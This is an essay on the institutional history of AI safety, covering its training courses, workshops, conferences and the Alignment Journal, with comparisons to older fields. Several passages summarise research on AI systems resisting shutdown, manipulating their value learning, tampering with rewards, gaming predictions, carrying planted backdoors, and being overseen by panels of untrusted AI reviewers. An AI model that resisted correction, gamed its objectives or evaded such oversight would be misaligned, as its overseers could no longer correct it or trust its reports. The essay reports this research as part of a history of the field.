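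The organisers of the 2022 alignment course went beyond surveys and looked up what participants were doing afterwards. Of the 342 people accepted, 18 were already working on AI safety, and 123 were doing so more or less full time about two years later. The organisers do not credit the course with all 105 newcomers, because 85 had already said they wanted to enter the field. They think most of the other 20 would not be working in the field without the course. At £440 a student, the course cost about £150,000, or about £7,500 for each of those 20.

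That would be cheap, but it depends on how the organisers read old application forms. ChatGPT came out the same year and jobs in AI safety multiplied, so some of the 20 might have entered the field anyway. Also looking up the more than one hundred applicants who did not get a place would have given a rough comparison, although they were presumably weaker candidates.

BlueDot now says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles", by its own definition, within six months of a course. It also gives grants of $20,000 to $200,000 to people who want to leave their jobs for the field, so some graduates may have moved more because of the money than the teaching.

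Attendance and finished work are harder to inflate. BlueDot Impact's *AI Alignment June 2024 retro* reports that 67 per cent of participants attended the eighth session, slightly fewer than before, which BlueDot thought was because it had made the course a week longer. Half completed a project, up from 36 per cent in the previous round.

Some people in the field thought the courses were a bad idea. Some argued that anyone capable of good research could work through the papers alone, as the existing researchers had done. An insider had told the founder of RAISE something similar, that the field needed to grow in quality more than in quantity. Erwan's co-founder answered that even very able people waste time designing their own curriculum and may miss the most important ideas. A more awkward objection was that the courses would get people excited about AGI, and that some would go on to build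 it. The organisers replied that most applicants wanted to work on safety, and that after ChatGPT everyone had heard of AGI anyway. They did not publish how many graduates went to work on making AI more capable, so the objection is hard to settle.

Other groups teach the same material in person. At the University of Groningen, AISIG's *Courses* reports that more than 40 students took the programme over two years. AI Safety Montréal's *AGI Strategy course*, which follows a BlueDot curriculum, began in November 2026 with three-hour sessions on Monday evenings for 10 to 12 people. MIT's student group, MAIA, has rewritten the readings, and its 2026 version covers American export controls on chips, which the seven-week curriculum of 2021 did not.

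### The Center for AI Safety's courses

Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety started its own teaching in the summer of 2022 with Machine Learning Safety Scholars, a paid programme mostly for undergraduates. Participants first learned machine learning from lectures that universities had already put online, then safety from lectures that Hendrycks recorded. Woodside reports in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective* that the programme lasted ten weeks and had discussion sections, office hours and programming assignments. He notes that his survey overrepresents people who finished, because the organisers required graduates to complete it.

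The same summer, the centre put the safety lectures online for self-study and announced them in *Announcing the Introduction to ML Safety course*. That autumn it ran them as an eight-week course with facilitators for students who already knew deep learning.

These courses required more technical skill than Cambridge's did. In a later version of the eight-week syllabus, students wrote code for two of four assignments, on topics such as making a model resist attacks and detecting unusual inputs, and also submitted written work. Hendrycks spent a week on accidents in other industries and why safeguards fail, and he later included a chapter on safety engineering in his textbook. He probably developed part of the book by teaching the material.

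The online course that the Center for AI Safety announced with the textbook ran from July to October 2024. The Groningen group switched to this course that academic year because it covered more than loss of control, including malicious use and people's growing dependence on AI. The free Coursera course that now accompanies the book has lessons in a set order but no scheduled group, as RAISE's did.

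### Short courses in the older fields

Computing had a curriculum of this kind in the summer of 1946, before it had degrees or textbooks. The University of Pennsylvania's Moore School of Electrical Engineering, where ENIAC was built, invited people from 20 organisations to learn how to design electronic computers. According to the University of Manchester's *The 1946 Moore School Lectures*, 28 people attended. The school planned the course in under two months.

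The course ran for eight weeks from 8 July and had 48 lectures. Participants usually heard one in the morning and spent the afternoon in informal seminars. The University of Manchester's *Moore School Computer Course 1946* lists the lectures in order. The early ones covered the history of calculating devices and the mathematics the machines would have to do. The last fifteen were mostly about designs for whole computers that no one had yet built. When participants asked to hear more about ENIAC, its staff added lectures.

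History of Information, a website on the history of media and computing, credits the lectures with the widespread adoption of designs like EDVAC's. The report on EDVAC had already been circulating for a year, so the lectures were not the only cause. But their audience included several people important to computing. Maurice Wilkes attended, and by August he had decided to build an EDVAC-type machine at Cambridge. He later co-wrote the first computing textbook. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, came from Bell Labs. I. J. Good, who in 1965 would write about machines that design better machines, represented the University of Manchester.

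The lectures did not become a textbook. The school recorded them on wire and asked the speakers to write them up, but some never did. It published the first half in late 1947 and the rest in June 1948. Six of the last fifteen lectures are lost.

Physicists have long run summer schools, where specialists lecture to doctoral students for a few weeks, and many people learned quantum information this way. It is hard to identify the first school to teach the subject, since existing schools on atoms and light could add a few lectures on it. The meetings on quantum computation in Turin in the 1990s were for people already doing the research, so they belong with workshops and conferences.

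Large laboratories do much of the training in climate modelling. The US National Center for Atmospheric Research teaches visiting scientists to run its models, and the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts trains staff from national weather services in numerical methods. Most participants already have a relevant degree and a job. As with the university courses, there is no obvious point at which weather training became climate training, so climate modelling, like quantum information, has no reliable date for this milestone.

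### Did AI safety do things in an unusual order?

About 1,500 people had taken the Cambridge programme or a BlueDot course by the end of 2023, before the first general AI safety textbooks came out in 2024. If BlueDot's yearly figures are running totals, the number was lower, but still at least 900. None of the older fields seems to have had courses of this size at the same stage; the Moore School, for example, taught 28 people.

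Courses also came before textbooks in computing and quantum computation. People who understand a new subject can usually lecture on it sooner than they can write a book about it. The Moore School lectures came a year before the first of Goldstine and von Neumann's reports on programming and several years before Wilkes's textbook. Preskill taught quantum computation at Caltech before that subject had a textbook, though his course was for credit.

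Comparing the number of participants is not fair either. In 1946 very few organisations could build a computer, and 20 of them sent someone to the Moore School in Philadelphia. The school may well have reached a larger share of its future field than BlueDot has. Many of BlueDot's participants have no plans to do research, and the organisers of the 2021 round doubted that a career in the field would suit every participant.

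Technology accounts for much of the difference in scale. Cambridge planned its second round to be local, but the pandemic moved it online and people applied from all over the world. Any new field can now run courses this way. The organisers were soon planning similar programmes on nuclear security, climate change and alternatives to meat. A physicist with Shor's result in 1994 might also have run an online course if video calls had been cheap.

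AI safety looks unusual in how long it relied on curricula instead of a textbook. Ngo could assign papers from rival schools of thought and leave each discussion group to argue about them, whereas a textbook writer would have had to explain how they fit together. This suited a field that disagreed about its basic problems, but it was hard on beginners, which is why Grey and his colleagues wrote the *AI Safety Atlas*.

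## Workshops at machine-learning conferences

A workshop is easier to start than a textbook or a degree course. The host conference provides the rooms and an audience, and the organisers find speakers and issue a call for papers. AI safety researchers were presenting work at workshops by January 2015, a year before Berkeley's first course on the subject.

To count as the field's first, a workshop must take place at a major AI or machine-learning conference, accept papers from anyone, and spend most of its programme on AI safety. The date of the first workshop shifts by fifteen years depending on what "safety" has to include.

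| What most of the programme must be about | First workshop |
|---|---|
| Attacks on learning systems | NIPS, December 2007 |
| The ethics of AI, with some papers on alignment | AAAI, January 2015 |
| Keeping machine-learning systems reliable when the stakes are high | ICML, June 2016 |
| Alignment | NIPS, December 2017 |
| Safety, with explicit attention to human extinction | NeurIPS, December 2022 |

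NIPS, which changed its abbreviation to NeurIPS in 2018, held a workshop in 2007 on attackers who try to fool spam filters and similar security software. Workshops on related subjects have continued since then. The organisers of BANDS, a 2023 ICLR workshop on hidden backdoors in models, list eight from 2017 to 2022, all with words like "security", "adversarial" or "trustworthy" in the title. But a fooled spam filter seldom causes serious harm, and its engineers were not thinking about very capable systems, so 2007 is too early a date for the first AI safety workshop.

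### Ethics workshops

On 25 January 2015 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) hosted a workshop on AI and ethics at its annual conference in Austin, Texas. Walsh (2015) edited the proceedings, *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics, Papers from the 2015 AAAI Workshop*. One speaker described the day in the University of Liverpool's *1st International Conference on AI and Ethics* (2015), whose title calls the workshop a conference. Some participants studied how society should use AI, and others, including the speaker, studied how to make a machine behave ethically.

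At least three of the papers were about alignment. MIRI's *New paper* (2014) summarises the best known, "Corrigibility". A corrigible system cooperates when its makers try to correct it or shut it down, but most goals give a machine a reason to resist, since it cannot finish its task once switched off. The researchers looked for a goal that would suit a machine with a shutdown button. A machine that values its task more than shutting down has a reason to keep people away from the button, while one that values shutting down more has a reason to get it pressed. They also wanted the machine to pass the shutdown behaviour on to any new systems it built. None of their proposals met every condition, and they left the problem "wide-open". Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, wrote about machines that learn their values from people and so have a motive to manipulate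 the learning. Hibbard (2015), in *Self-Modeling Agents and Reward Generator Corruption*, considered machines that might tamper with the source of their own rewards.

The workshop also covered a good deal of ordinary ethics, so its date, like that of Columbia's 2018 course, counts only by a lenient standard. It ran twice more. The organisers of the 2016 edition listed "AI as a threat to or saviour for humanity" among their topics in the Future of Life Institute's *AI, Ethics and Society* (2016). The morning talks at the last edition included one on why AI practitioners should learn ethics and another that argued against AI altogether, according to UNSW's *3rd International Workshop on AI, Ethics and Society* (2017).

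On 10 December 2015, Osborne, Weller and Shanahan ran *Algorithms Among Us*, a symposium on the subject at NIPS, from three in the afternoon until nine. Symposia were a longer kind of session that the conference had just revived. According to *Machine Learning Futures* (2016), the conference organisers wanted them for large topics, such as deep learning, that threatened to dominate the main programme. They chose three topics that year.

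Imperial College London's *Algorithms Among Us* (2015) advertised privacy, military robotics, employment and liability, but the panels covered much more. Krakovna (2015), a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute who helped organise them, wrote in *Highlights and impressions from NIPS conference on machine learning* that the first was about near-term effects, the second about when general AI might arrive, and the third about research priorities. On the third, Shane Legg of DeepMind recommended work on keeping a system's goals stable, on interrupting and containing it, and on formalising thought experiments such as those in *Superintelligence*. Bostrom was also on that panel, according to Cambridge Semantics, a software company that employed another of the panellists. Andrew Ng, then at Baidu, compared worrying about general AI to worrying about overpopulation on Alpha Centauri, but also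 thought somebody should be doing long-term safety research.

Two of the three panels were about advanced AI, so the symposium was closer to AI safety than the Austin workshop. But it consisted of panels and accompanying talks, so researchers had no way to present unfinished papers. Counting it as a workshop anyway would date the first one to December 2015.

### From reliability to alignment

In April 2016 Steinhardt (2016), then a doctoral student at Stanford, circulated *CfP*, a call for papers for an ICML workshop named Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild. He asked how anyone can be confident that a system that has performed well will keep doing so when its inputs are new or chosen by an adversary. One example is a self-driving car that learned to drive in California and then encounters snow. The workshop took place in New York on 23 June, the same week that Steinhardt and his co-authors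 released "Concrete Problems in AI Safety".

The workshop returned at NIPS that December with a broader question. In their abstract, the organisers also asked about systems deployed "on a scale where human monitoring becomes difficult or infeasible", which is one of the five problems in "Concrete Problems". The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge University counts 29 papers "in AI safety" at the workshop, though as a co-sponsor it has reason to count generously. An account of the conference on the Future of Life Institute's website is more measured, saying that the workshop "also covered long-term problems" while two other events kept to near-term ones. ICML hosted a third edition in 2017, on how systems can withstand attacks and bad data, detect changed conditions, and adapt.

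By a strict definition, AI safety's first workshop was therefore held in 2016. The June programme may have leaned too heavily towards robustness to count, but the December workshop was held the same year.

If only workshops on alignment count, the first was *Aligned Artificial Intelligence*, on 9 December 2017. Three of the five people behind the 2016 NIPS workshop (Steinhardt, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and David Duvenaud) ran it with David Krueger and Anca Dragan, who had taught Berkeley's first course. Their abstract began by arguing that people often do the wrong thing because their incentives reward it, so we should expect the same of machines. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield extended this comparison in a talk on incomplete contracts. No employer can write a contract that covers every situation, and employees fill the gaps with common sense and an idea of what a court would say, but a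 machine with a badly written reward has neither to draw on.

The one-day workshop had ten talks and a poster session, and ended with half an hour on open problems. Paul Christiano spoke on learning from human feedback, Jan Leike on learning reward functions, and Ian Goodfellow on how resistance to adversarial attacks might contribute to alignment. Almost all of the programme was relevant to alignment researchers, unlike that of the Austin workshop.

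### SafeAI, AISafety and Safe ML

AAAI and another general AI conference, the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI), have hosted the longest-running workshops. SafeAI first met at AAAI in Honolulu on 27 January 2019, and AISafety met at IJCAI in Macao that August. Their organisers overlapped and came largely from engineering. The *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019* lists Espinoza, Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues, with affiliations including Lockheed Martin and CEA, a French research agency. One of these colleagues, Xiaowei Huang of Liverpool, later co-wrote *Machine Learning Safety*.

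CSER's *SafeAI Workshop* (2019) reports 22 papers at the first SafeAI. An IBM team won the best-paper award for a method of detecting backdoors, which an attacker plants by slipping doctored examples into a model's training data. The model behaves normally until its input contains the attacker's trigger. The team recorded how the network's inner units responded to each training example and grouped similar responses into clusters, since doctored examples tend to form their own cluster. The invited speaker, Peter Eckersley, spoke about why an AGI should not have a utility function, a single score that it tries to maximise.

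Such a mixture is hard to review. *SafeAI2022 Intro* (Espinoza, Castillo-Effen and colleagues, 2022) warned the audience that "it's probably possible to harshly criticise any paper here today", since most authors would have missed something that mattered to another discipline. The call for that summer's workshop in Vienna (AISafety, 2022) invited work on "safety of AGI systems" and on how to certify industrial machinery. Two or three reviewers read each paper, and the organisers published proceedings, unlike those of most machine-learning workshops. They were also willing to consider papers that IJCAI had rejected. An engineer whose university wants published papers gets more from AISafety than from a NeurIPS workshop, though the reviewing may be no stricter.

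ICLR hosted the Safe ML workshop in 2019, the first year the conference organised its workshops by topic. In *ICLR Safe ML Workshop Report*, Krakovna (2019) writes that she and her fellow organisers wanted to bring together researchers working on near-term and long-term safety. They divided the subject into specification (defining what a system is for), robustness (making it withstand disturbances) and assurance (monitoring and controlling it). About 100 people attended.

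| Subject | Accepted papers |
|---|---|
| Adversarial examples | 14 |
| Long-term safety and alignment | 5 |
| Interpretability | 5 |
| Safe reinforcement learning | 3 |
| Other robustness | 3 |
| Fairness | 2 |
| Verification | 2 |
| Privacy | 1 |

Long-term papers made up one in seven of those accepted. Krakovna explains that half of the near-term submissions were about adversarial examples, so the accepted papers also leaned toward that topic. An open call attracts the largest group in the field, which in 2019 was people who studied attacks on image classifiers. One of the five long-term papers showed that a learning system can have an incentive to change its situation instead of doing its job. For example, a household robot that has to predict whether its owner will want coffee could wake the owner early every morning, which makes the prediction easy.

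The panellists agreed that a system that games its reward can be seen as finding adversarial examples for the reward function, so research on reward gaming might help with adversarial examples, and vice versa. They also warned that similar problems may need different solutions, and that a fix for today's systems might be too narrow to help with alignment.

### Existential risk at NeurIPS

Hendrycks, Krakovna, Steinhardt, Dawn Song and Nicholas Carlini ran the Workshop on Machine Learning Safety online at NeurIPS on 9 December 2022. It covered robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which meant using machine learning against wider dangers such as cyberattacks. Sedghi, Lin and colleagues (2022) report in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Workshops* that the conference accepted 63 of 106 proposals, 15 of them as virtual events.

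The organisers advertised it as the first workshop "to our knowledge" at a top machine-learning conference to emphasise and explicitly discuss existential risks, meaning those that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. The programme of the 2017 alignment workshop, the most likely counterexample, supports the claim, since neither its abstract nor any talk title mentions extinction or catastrophe. Its organisers wrote about users, society, and systems that "hack" their rewards. Several speakers worried about much worse outcomes, and someone may have raised them in the closing discussion, but the workshop did not emphasise them. Steinhardt helped to run both workshops, so he was well placed to judge the claim.

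The description NeurIPS published for the 2022 workshop doesn't mention existential risks either. It refers to "long-term and long-tail safety risks." Someone who read only the two official descriptions would have no reason to call the 2022 workshop the first of its kind.

The difference was the prizes, which totaled $100,000. According to the ML Safety Newsletter, half was for the best papers and half for papers that discussed how their work related to reducing catastrophic or existential risks from AI. Entrants for the second half had to engage with existing arguments about such risks or with strategies for reducing them, but they did not have to change their research. For example, someone who had built a detector for tampered models could enter by explaining, in a few pages, how an undetected backdoor might contribute to a catastrophe and how much the detector would help. The money encouraged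 ordinary machine-learning researchers to read the arguments, though it could equally have led some to write a few dutiful paragraphs while remaining unconvinced.

Researchers at Oxford won one of the best-paper awards (University of Oxford, *Best Paper Award at recent NeurIPS Workshop*). They used measures of distance to stop a system from causing side effects while it completed its task, a problem that "Concrete Problems" illustrates with a cleaning robot and a vase.

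The claim to be first is true but rather narrow. The 2015 symposium, which had Bostrom on a panel, was not a workshop, and the 2016 AAAI workshop on AI as a threat to humanity took place at a conference on AI in general, not machine learning.

### Since 2022

SafeAI and AISafety both met again in 2023. At the machine-learning conferences, safety workshops became more numerous and more specialised after ChatGPT's release. In 2024 ICML hosted one on the next generation of AI safety and another on mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside a network. That December NeurIPS had workshops on safe generative AI and on aligning systems with people who disagree. In 2025 ICML added a workshop on technical AI governance, and the interpretability workshop moved to NeurIPS.

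NeurIPS has become much more selective about workshops, accepting 59 per cent of proposals in 2022 and 22 per cent for 2026. Workshops also matter less to AI safety than they did in 2016, when there were few other venues for safety papers. In 2025 the main conferences accepted more than a thousand safety papers.

### New subjects at other fields' meetings

Ethan Bernstein and Umesh Vazirani presented a paper on the power of quantum computers in 1993 at the Symposium on Theory of Computing, one of the two leading conferences on the theory of computing. In November 1994 Peter Shor presented his factoring algorithm at the other, the Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science, in Santa Fe. Quantum computing's nearest equivalent to AI safety's first workshop therefore dates from 1993, or from 1994 for Shor's paper, which drew many researchers to the field.

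The match is not very close, though. Shor's paper was in the main programme, where a committee judged it against papers on every other part of the subject, whereas workshop organisers choose papers from people who already share their interest. A closer match is the paper on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning that Hadfield-Menell and his colleagues presented in the main programme of NIPS in 2016.

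Shor also answered a question about the difficulty of factoring that his hosts, theorists of computing, had cared about long before they cared about quantum mechanics. They could check his proof without believing that anyone would ever build a quantum computer. The organizers of the safety workshops were asking machine-learning researchers to take up a new question, and had no result that would oblige them to do so.

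Computing also appeared at another field's conference, when the American Mathematical Society met at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire in September 1940. George Stibitz of Bell Labs let the mathematicians type problems on a teleprinter, and a relay calculator in New York sent back the answers. Norbert Wiener tried it, as did John Mauchly, who later designed ENIAC with J. Presper Eckert. This was a demonstration rather than a workshop, and by the time computing had enough researchers to fill a day, they were organising their own meetings.

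Climate modelling has no comparable date for a first workshop, because the first climate modellers were meteorologists and presented their papers at existing meteorology meetings.

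## Standalone conferences and journals

Researchers who want more than a workshop can start their own conference or journal. A standalone conference must recur, call for papers, devote most of its programme to the field, and have its own organisers choose the papers, dates and scope. It may still use another organisation's venue. The call for papers allows people the organisers don't know to take part if their results are good enough. A first meeting counts only once a second has followed, since nobody can tell at the time whether it will recur. The strict date is the year of the first meeting that met all these criteria, and the lenient date is the year of the first meeting in a series that met some of them only later.

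### Meetings by invitation

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute brought AI researchers, economists and philosophers to San Juan, Puerto Rico, to discuss where AI was heading. The meeting produced an open letter on research priorities, and Elon Musk gave $10 million for research soon afterwards. The institute held a second meeting in January 2017 at Asilomar, California, where participants agreed on 23 principles for developing AI safely. It held a third in Puerto Rico in 2019.

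These meetings were recurring and standalone, so they lack only a call for papers. If one were not required, AI safety's first conference would date from before the field's take-off. But the participants came to settle priorities rather than present findings, and a doctoral student with a good result and no contacts could not get in. The 1981 Endicott House meeting on the physics of computation was similar, but it is easier to rule out because it happened only once.

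The Alignment Workshops, which the non-profit FAR.AI runs, are harder to classify. According to *London Alignment Workshop*, the meeting in London on 2 and 3 March 2026 followed others in San Diego, Singapore, Vienna, New Orleans and San Francisco. Most of the earlier workshops took place in the same city and at about the same time as a large machine-learning conference, which saved participants a second trip, but FAR.AI chose the programme, so the series is independent despite its name. It exists mainly for leading machine-learning researchers to discuss the risks of AGI, and it seems closer to the Puerto Rico meetings than to a conference that ranks submitted papers.

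### Conferences on ethics and security

Two conferences with open calls for papers began in February 2018. The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES) met in New Orleans alongside AAAI's annual conference, and the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, then known as FAT* and now as FAccT, met in New York.

FAT* belongs to AI ethics. In one of its best-known early papers, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. It misclassified up to 35 per cent of darker-skinned women and less than 1 per cent of lighter-skinned men. This was a serious failure, but researchers didn't need a theory of advanced AI to find it.

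AIES is harder to classify. Gillian Hadfield compared badly written rewards to incomplete contracts at the 2017 alignment workshop, and the comparison became an AIES paper in 2019. However, AAAI (2026), the proceedings of the ninth meeting, held in Malmö in October 2026, describes AIES as a conference for work on morality, law, policy and the social sciences. Alignment papers are welcome there, but most participants come for other work. The first AIES also depended partly on AAAI, since it was held together with the AAAI conference. Someone who counts AI ethics as part of AI safety would date the field's first conference to 2018.

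The IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML) first met in February 2023 in Raleigh, North Carolina. Its papers are largely about attacks on models, defences and the privacy of training data. Like Huang's textbook, it covers one part of AI safety thoroughly, so 2023 counts as the date of the field's first standalone conference only if covering that part is enough.

Other fields' conferences have also started to accept safety papers. FORC (2026), the call for papers for a symposium on the mathematics of responsible computing at Stanford in June 2027, lists AI safety and alignment last among nine topics, after fairness, privacy and electoral redistricting, and requires authors to prove their central claims. AAAI went further and gave AI alignment its own submission timetable for its 2026 conference, but the alignment papers are still part of AAAI's conference.

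### Tokyo, Berkeley and Paris

The first independent meetings that were mostly about AI safety and lasted beyond their first year began in 2024. The Technical AI Safety Conference met in Tokyo that April. Applied Adversarial Epistemics Tracker's *Open calls for papers*, a list of deadlines, describes the third edition, at Oxford on 14 May 2026, as free and open to people with no research background. Papers were due by 1 May, which left only thirteen days for review, so acceptance there is probably weak evidence of a paper's quality.

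About 120 people attended ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of alignment, in Berkeley, California, from 28 August to 3 September 2024. The organisers invited people to apply for free places and to propose and lead their own sessions (ILIAD, 2024). They also planned sessions on agent foundations, which the first textbooks largely left out, and on singular learning theory, which uses geometry to study how neural networks learn.

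Participants applied to the first ILIAD as individuals rather than by submitting papers, though the organisers published nine of their papers the following spring. For the second, in August 2025, ILIAD planned a call for papers with peer review and offered featured talks to authors whose work was provisionally accepted. By a strict standard, ILIAD became a standalone conference that year. The third took place in August 2026, and the organisers expected 150 to 200 people, according to ILIAD's *Announcing* (2026).

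The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) held its first conference a few months earlier, on 6 and 7 February 2025, at the headquarters of the OECD in Paris, just before a government summit on AI in the same city. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* notes that attendance was by invitation. The association based its invitations on statements of interest or abstracts for talks and posters, so, unlike at Puerto Rico and Asilomar, people the organisers didn't know could get in.

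The association met again at UNESCO House in Paris from 24 to 26 February 2026, as Werner reports in *BABL AI to Contribute to AI Governance Workshop and Panel at IASEAI’26* (2026). Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety* (2026) puts attendance at more than 800 researchers from 65 countries. By then the association was hosting other groups' workshops, including AIMII, a new workshop on AI and manipulation that asked for abstracts for a session on the last day.

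The association's name covers both safety and ethics, and its conference drew people from government, industry and civil society as well as researchers. A strict reader might therefore class it with AIES. The date would not change, because ILIAD has a narrower subject and met the conditions in the same year. AI safety's first standalone conference was held in 2025 by the strict standard and in 2024 by the lenient one.

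### Why the field went without a journal

Some of the field's founders chose an online forum over a journal. In 2018 a group connected with LessWrong opened the Alignment Forum, a website where researchers post their work and comment on each other's. Pablo (2022) quotes their reasons in an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum. They thought the problem required many researchers with very different approaches to coordinate. Two decades earlier they might have started a conference or a journal, but they thought an online forum could review work faster and more thoroughly.

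A forum post can attract expert criticism within hours, whereas a journal's reviewers may take months. It is less clear that the criticism is thorough, because nobody has to read a forum post. The researchers who later founded the Alignment Journal argue that only the most popular posts get deep scrutiny. They also note that universities treat such criticism as informal, so the people who write it get little credit.

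By April 2025 there was still nothing like an academic journal on alignment, according to ILIAD (2025). ILIAD's organisers thought academics and alignment researchers had some reason to distrust each other. Some academics found alignment research sloppy and ignorant of earlier work, while some alignment researchers found academics slow and unwilling to face the hard problems. The organisers hoped that one venue could combine the strengths of both groups. They pointed to game theory and cybernetics as fields that had benefited from an early conference followed by a journal.

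They started with a trial, publishing the nine papers from the 2024 conference as a first issue of proceedings. The process took more than eight months, which they called "silly". They assigned each author two papers to review at random, so people often reviewed work outside their expertise. But the number and quality of the submissions were enough to justify a second issue.

For that issue they paid reviewers about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, plus $100 to whoever summarised the reviewers' discussion, which came to roughly $850 a paper. First reports arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. The organisers thought paying for the whole exchange might help, though they couldn't separate the effect of the money from the effect of the conference deadline.

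### The Alignment Journal

The Alignment Journal grew out of this experiment. Its managing editors are Dan MacKinlay, a former research scientist at Australia's national science agency, and Jess Riedel, who had compiled the database of safety research with Deibel. In an Alignment Journal post explaining their plans, the founders say alignment research is scattered across venues, each with its own shortcomings. Traditional journals are slow, and their editors often don't know the alignment literature. Machine-learning conferences favour gains in performance over understanding, and their reviewers are rushed. Workshops filter papers poorly and offer no formal publication.

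Machine-learning researchers preferred conferences, but the founders chose a journal because authors could submit at any time of year and editors could recruit reviewers from neighbouring subjects. Conferences draw reviewers mostly from people who have submitted papers. The founders also thought that deadlines make reviewers careless. Their main practical reason was that organising a meeting would take effort away from reviewing.

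Payment is the most unusual part of the plan. The founders proposed to spend about $3,000 a paper on reviewers, and offered this schedule as a starting point, in dollars:

$$\text{payment} = q\,(100 + 20p) + 100w + 300a$$

Here *p* is the number of pages without appendices, *q* is 2 for an excellent review and 1 otherwise, *w* is the number of weeks by which the reviewer beats a four-week deadline, and *a* is 1 if the reviewer writes the published summary and 0 otherwise. For a 20-page paper, a reviewer earns $600 for a standard review finished one week early, and $1,500 for an excellent review finished two weeks early with the summary.

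The founders listed ways that paying reviewers might go wrong. Reviewers might quarrel with editors over whether a review was excellent, and editors might be generous to their friends. Outsiders could see the payments as another way for researchers to pocket charitable money. Some government employees and foreign students may not be allowed to accept payment, so the journal would offer to donate their fees to a charity, which is a weaker incentive. The founders called the scheme an experiment and said they would scrap it if it had bad effects.

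The organisers defended the expense mostly by estimating that an ordinary research paper in the United States costs between $50,000 and $200,000 to produce, so $3,000 to have experts read it carefully is a small addition. This is persuasive if paying reviewers does lead to more careful reading. The 2025 proceedings don't show whether it does, because the organisers had not yet surveyed or paid the reviewers when they described the trial.

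The second unusual feature is the reviewer's own summary, which the founders first called a "reviewer abstract". An author's abstract is partly an advertisement, and an acceptance tells readers only that the paper got in, though the decision may have followed a long argument. The reviewer's summary is supposed to explain what the paper contributes, where it is weak, and who should read it. Authors need not endorse the summary, but they may withdraw the paper if they can't accept it after negotiation.

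For example, in a paper in the 2025 proceedings, Abram Demski proved that, in a certain class of problems, an agent that follows updateless decision theory has no reason to rewrite its own way of deciding. Such an agent chooses a policy for all situations in advance, without updating on what it later observes. Daniel Herrmann, who reviewed the paper, praised its definition of a fair test of a decision theory. He also warned that the theorems rest on strong assumptions and, as few authors would say of their own work, that readers hoping for new mathematics "may find the proofs anticlimactic".

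Under the founders' plan, reviewers are anonymous while they argue with the authors in private, and the journal publishes the reviewers' names by default if it accepts the paper. Anyone may volunteer to review a paper on the list of submissions, an idea the founders had seen at the journal SciPost Physics. Authors and reviewers may use language models freely but are responsible for what they submit.

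### Scope, money and first papers

The journal's scope is narrow. In a later Alignment Journal announcement, the editors ask for claims whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark", such as a theorem, a formal framework, or a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong. They welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea. They will reject without review benchmarks, tests of dangerous abilities with no theoretical advance, and attacks and defences that don't engage with theory. For now, they are unlikely to consider work on governance or ethics.

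These exclusions rule out much of what AI safety researchers publish, including many papers on adversarial examples. The editors reason that machine-learning conferences already serve such work, while theory has no good venue. The field's first journal therefore covers alignment theory rather than AI safety as a whole, and a strict reader could say that AI safety still has no journal of its own.

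The journal is archival, though it will consider a substantially extended version of a conference paper. The founders hesitated over this rule because, although archival publication earns more respect, authors who doubt that a new journal will last may not want to use their only chance to publish a paper there. Authors must post a preprint under their own names, so submissions are not anonymous, unlike those at NeurIPS.

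Eight senior editors make the scholarly decisions. One of them, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, helped run the 2017 alignment workshop, and others come from statistics, philosophy and neuroscience. There are also seven advisers, who have no say over individual papers. They include Paul Christiano, Victoria Krakovna, and the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and works on AI safety at OpenAI.

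Donors pay for all of this. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, which pools money from several donors, covered the first year, the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a supplement, and NTT Research gave in-kind support. The journal charges neither authors nor readers, so unlike a commercial publisher it has no income from fees or subscriptions. The editors expect to leave their parent organisation, Principles of Intelligence, and form an independent non-profit.

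At first the Alignment Journal's editors took papers only by invitation, and they had named April as the earliest they could accept any. They opened submissions to everyone in October 2026, as planned, and MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues announced this on 22 October in *The Alignment Journal* (2026). When submissions opened, the journal's homepage listed four papers under review, with three of the nine reviewers' places filled. It is too early to say whether paying reviewers attracts enough of them.

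One of the four papers shows the kind of claim the editors want. Its subject is a panel of AI reviewers that must approve another AI system's actions when none of the reviewers can be trusted individually. Each reviewer reports whether a proposed action *x* is better, by its own lights, than a safe default. Suppose the person's gain from the action, *g*₀, can be written in terms of the reviewers' gains as

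$$g_0(x) = \sum_i \lambda_i\, g_i(x) + r(x), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\; r(x) \ge 0 .$$

If every reviewer approves, each *g*ᵢ is at least zero, so *g*₀ is too, and the person does no worse than with the default. To tolerate *k* disapprovals, the same must hold after any *k* reviewers leave the panel. The paper proves that this condition is also necessary. So the panel can be safe even if no member shares the person's goals, provided that the members' interests together cover what the person cares about. The paper also tests existing models, but the theorem doesn't depend on them, whereas a benchmark paper would lose much of its interest once companies replaced the models it measured.

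AI safety's first journal dates from 2026, or possibly slightly later if it is dated from its first published article rather than its first submissions.

### The older fields

The dates below follow the same standards. The alternatives are earlier meetings and journals that don't meet one of the conditions or that cover a broader subject.

| Field | First standalone conference | Earlier alternative | First journal | Earlier alternative |
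|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | IASEAI, 2025 | Technical AI Safety Conference and ILIAD, 2024 | Alignment Journal, 2026 | None |
| Quantum information | QIP, 1998 | Physics and Computation workshop, 1992 | *Quantum Information & Computation*, 2001 | None |
| Computer science | ACM, 1947 | None | *Journal of the ACM*, 1954 | *Mathematical Tables and Other Aids to Computation*, 1943 |
| Climate modelling | No clear date | Stockholm, 1974 (once only) | *Climate Dynamics*, 1986 | *Climatic Change*, 1977 |

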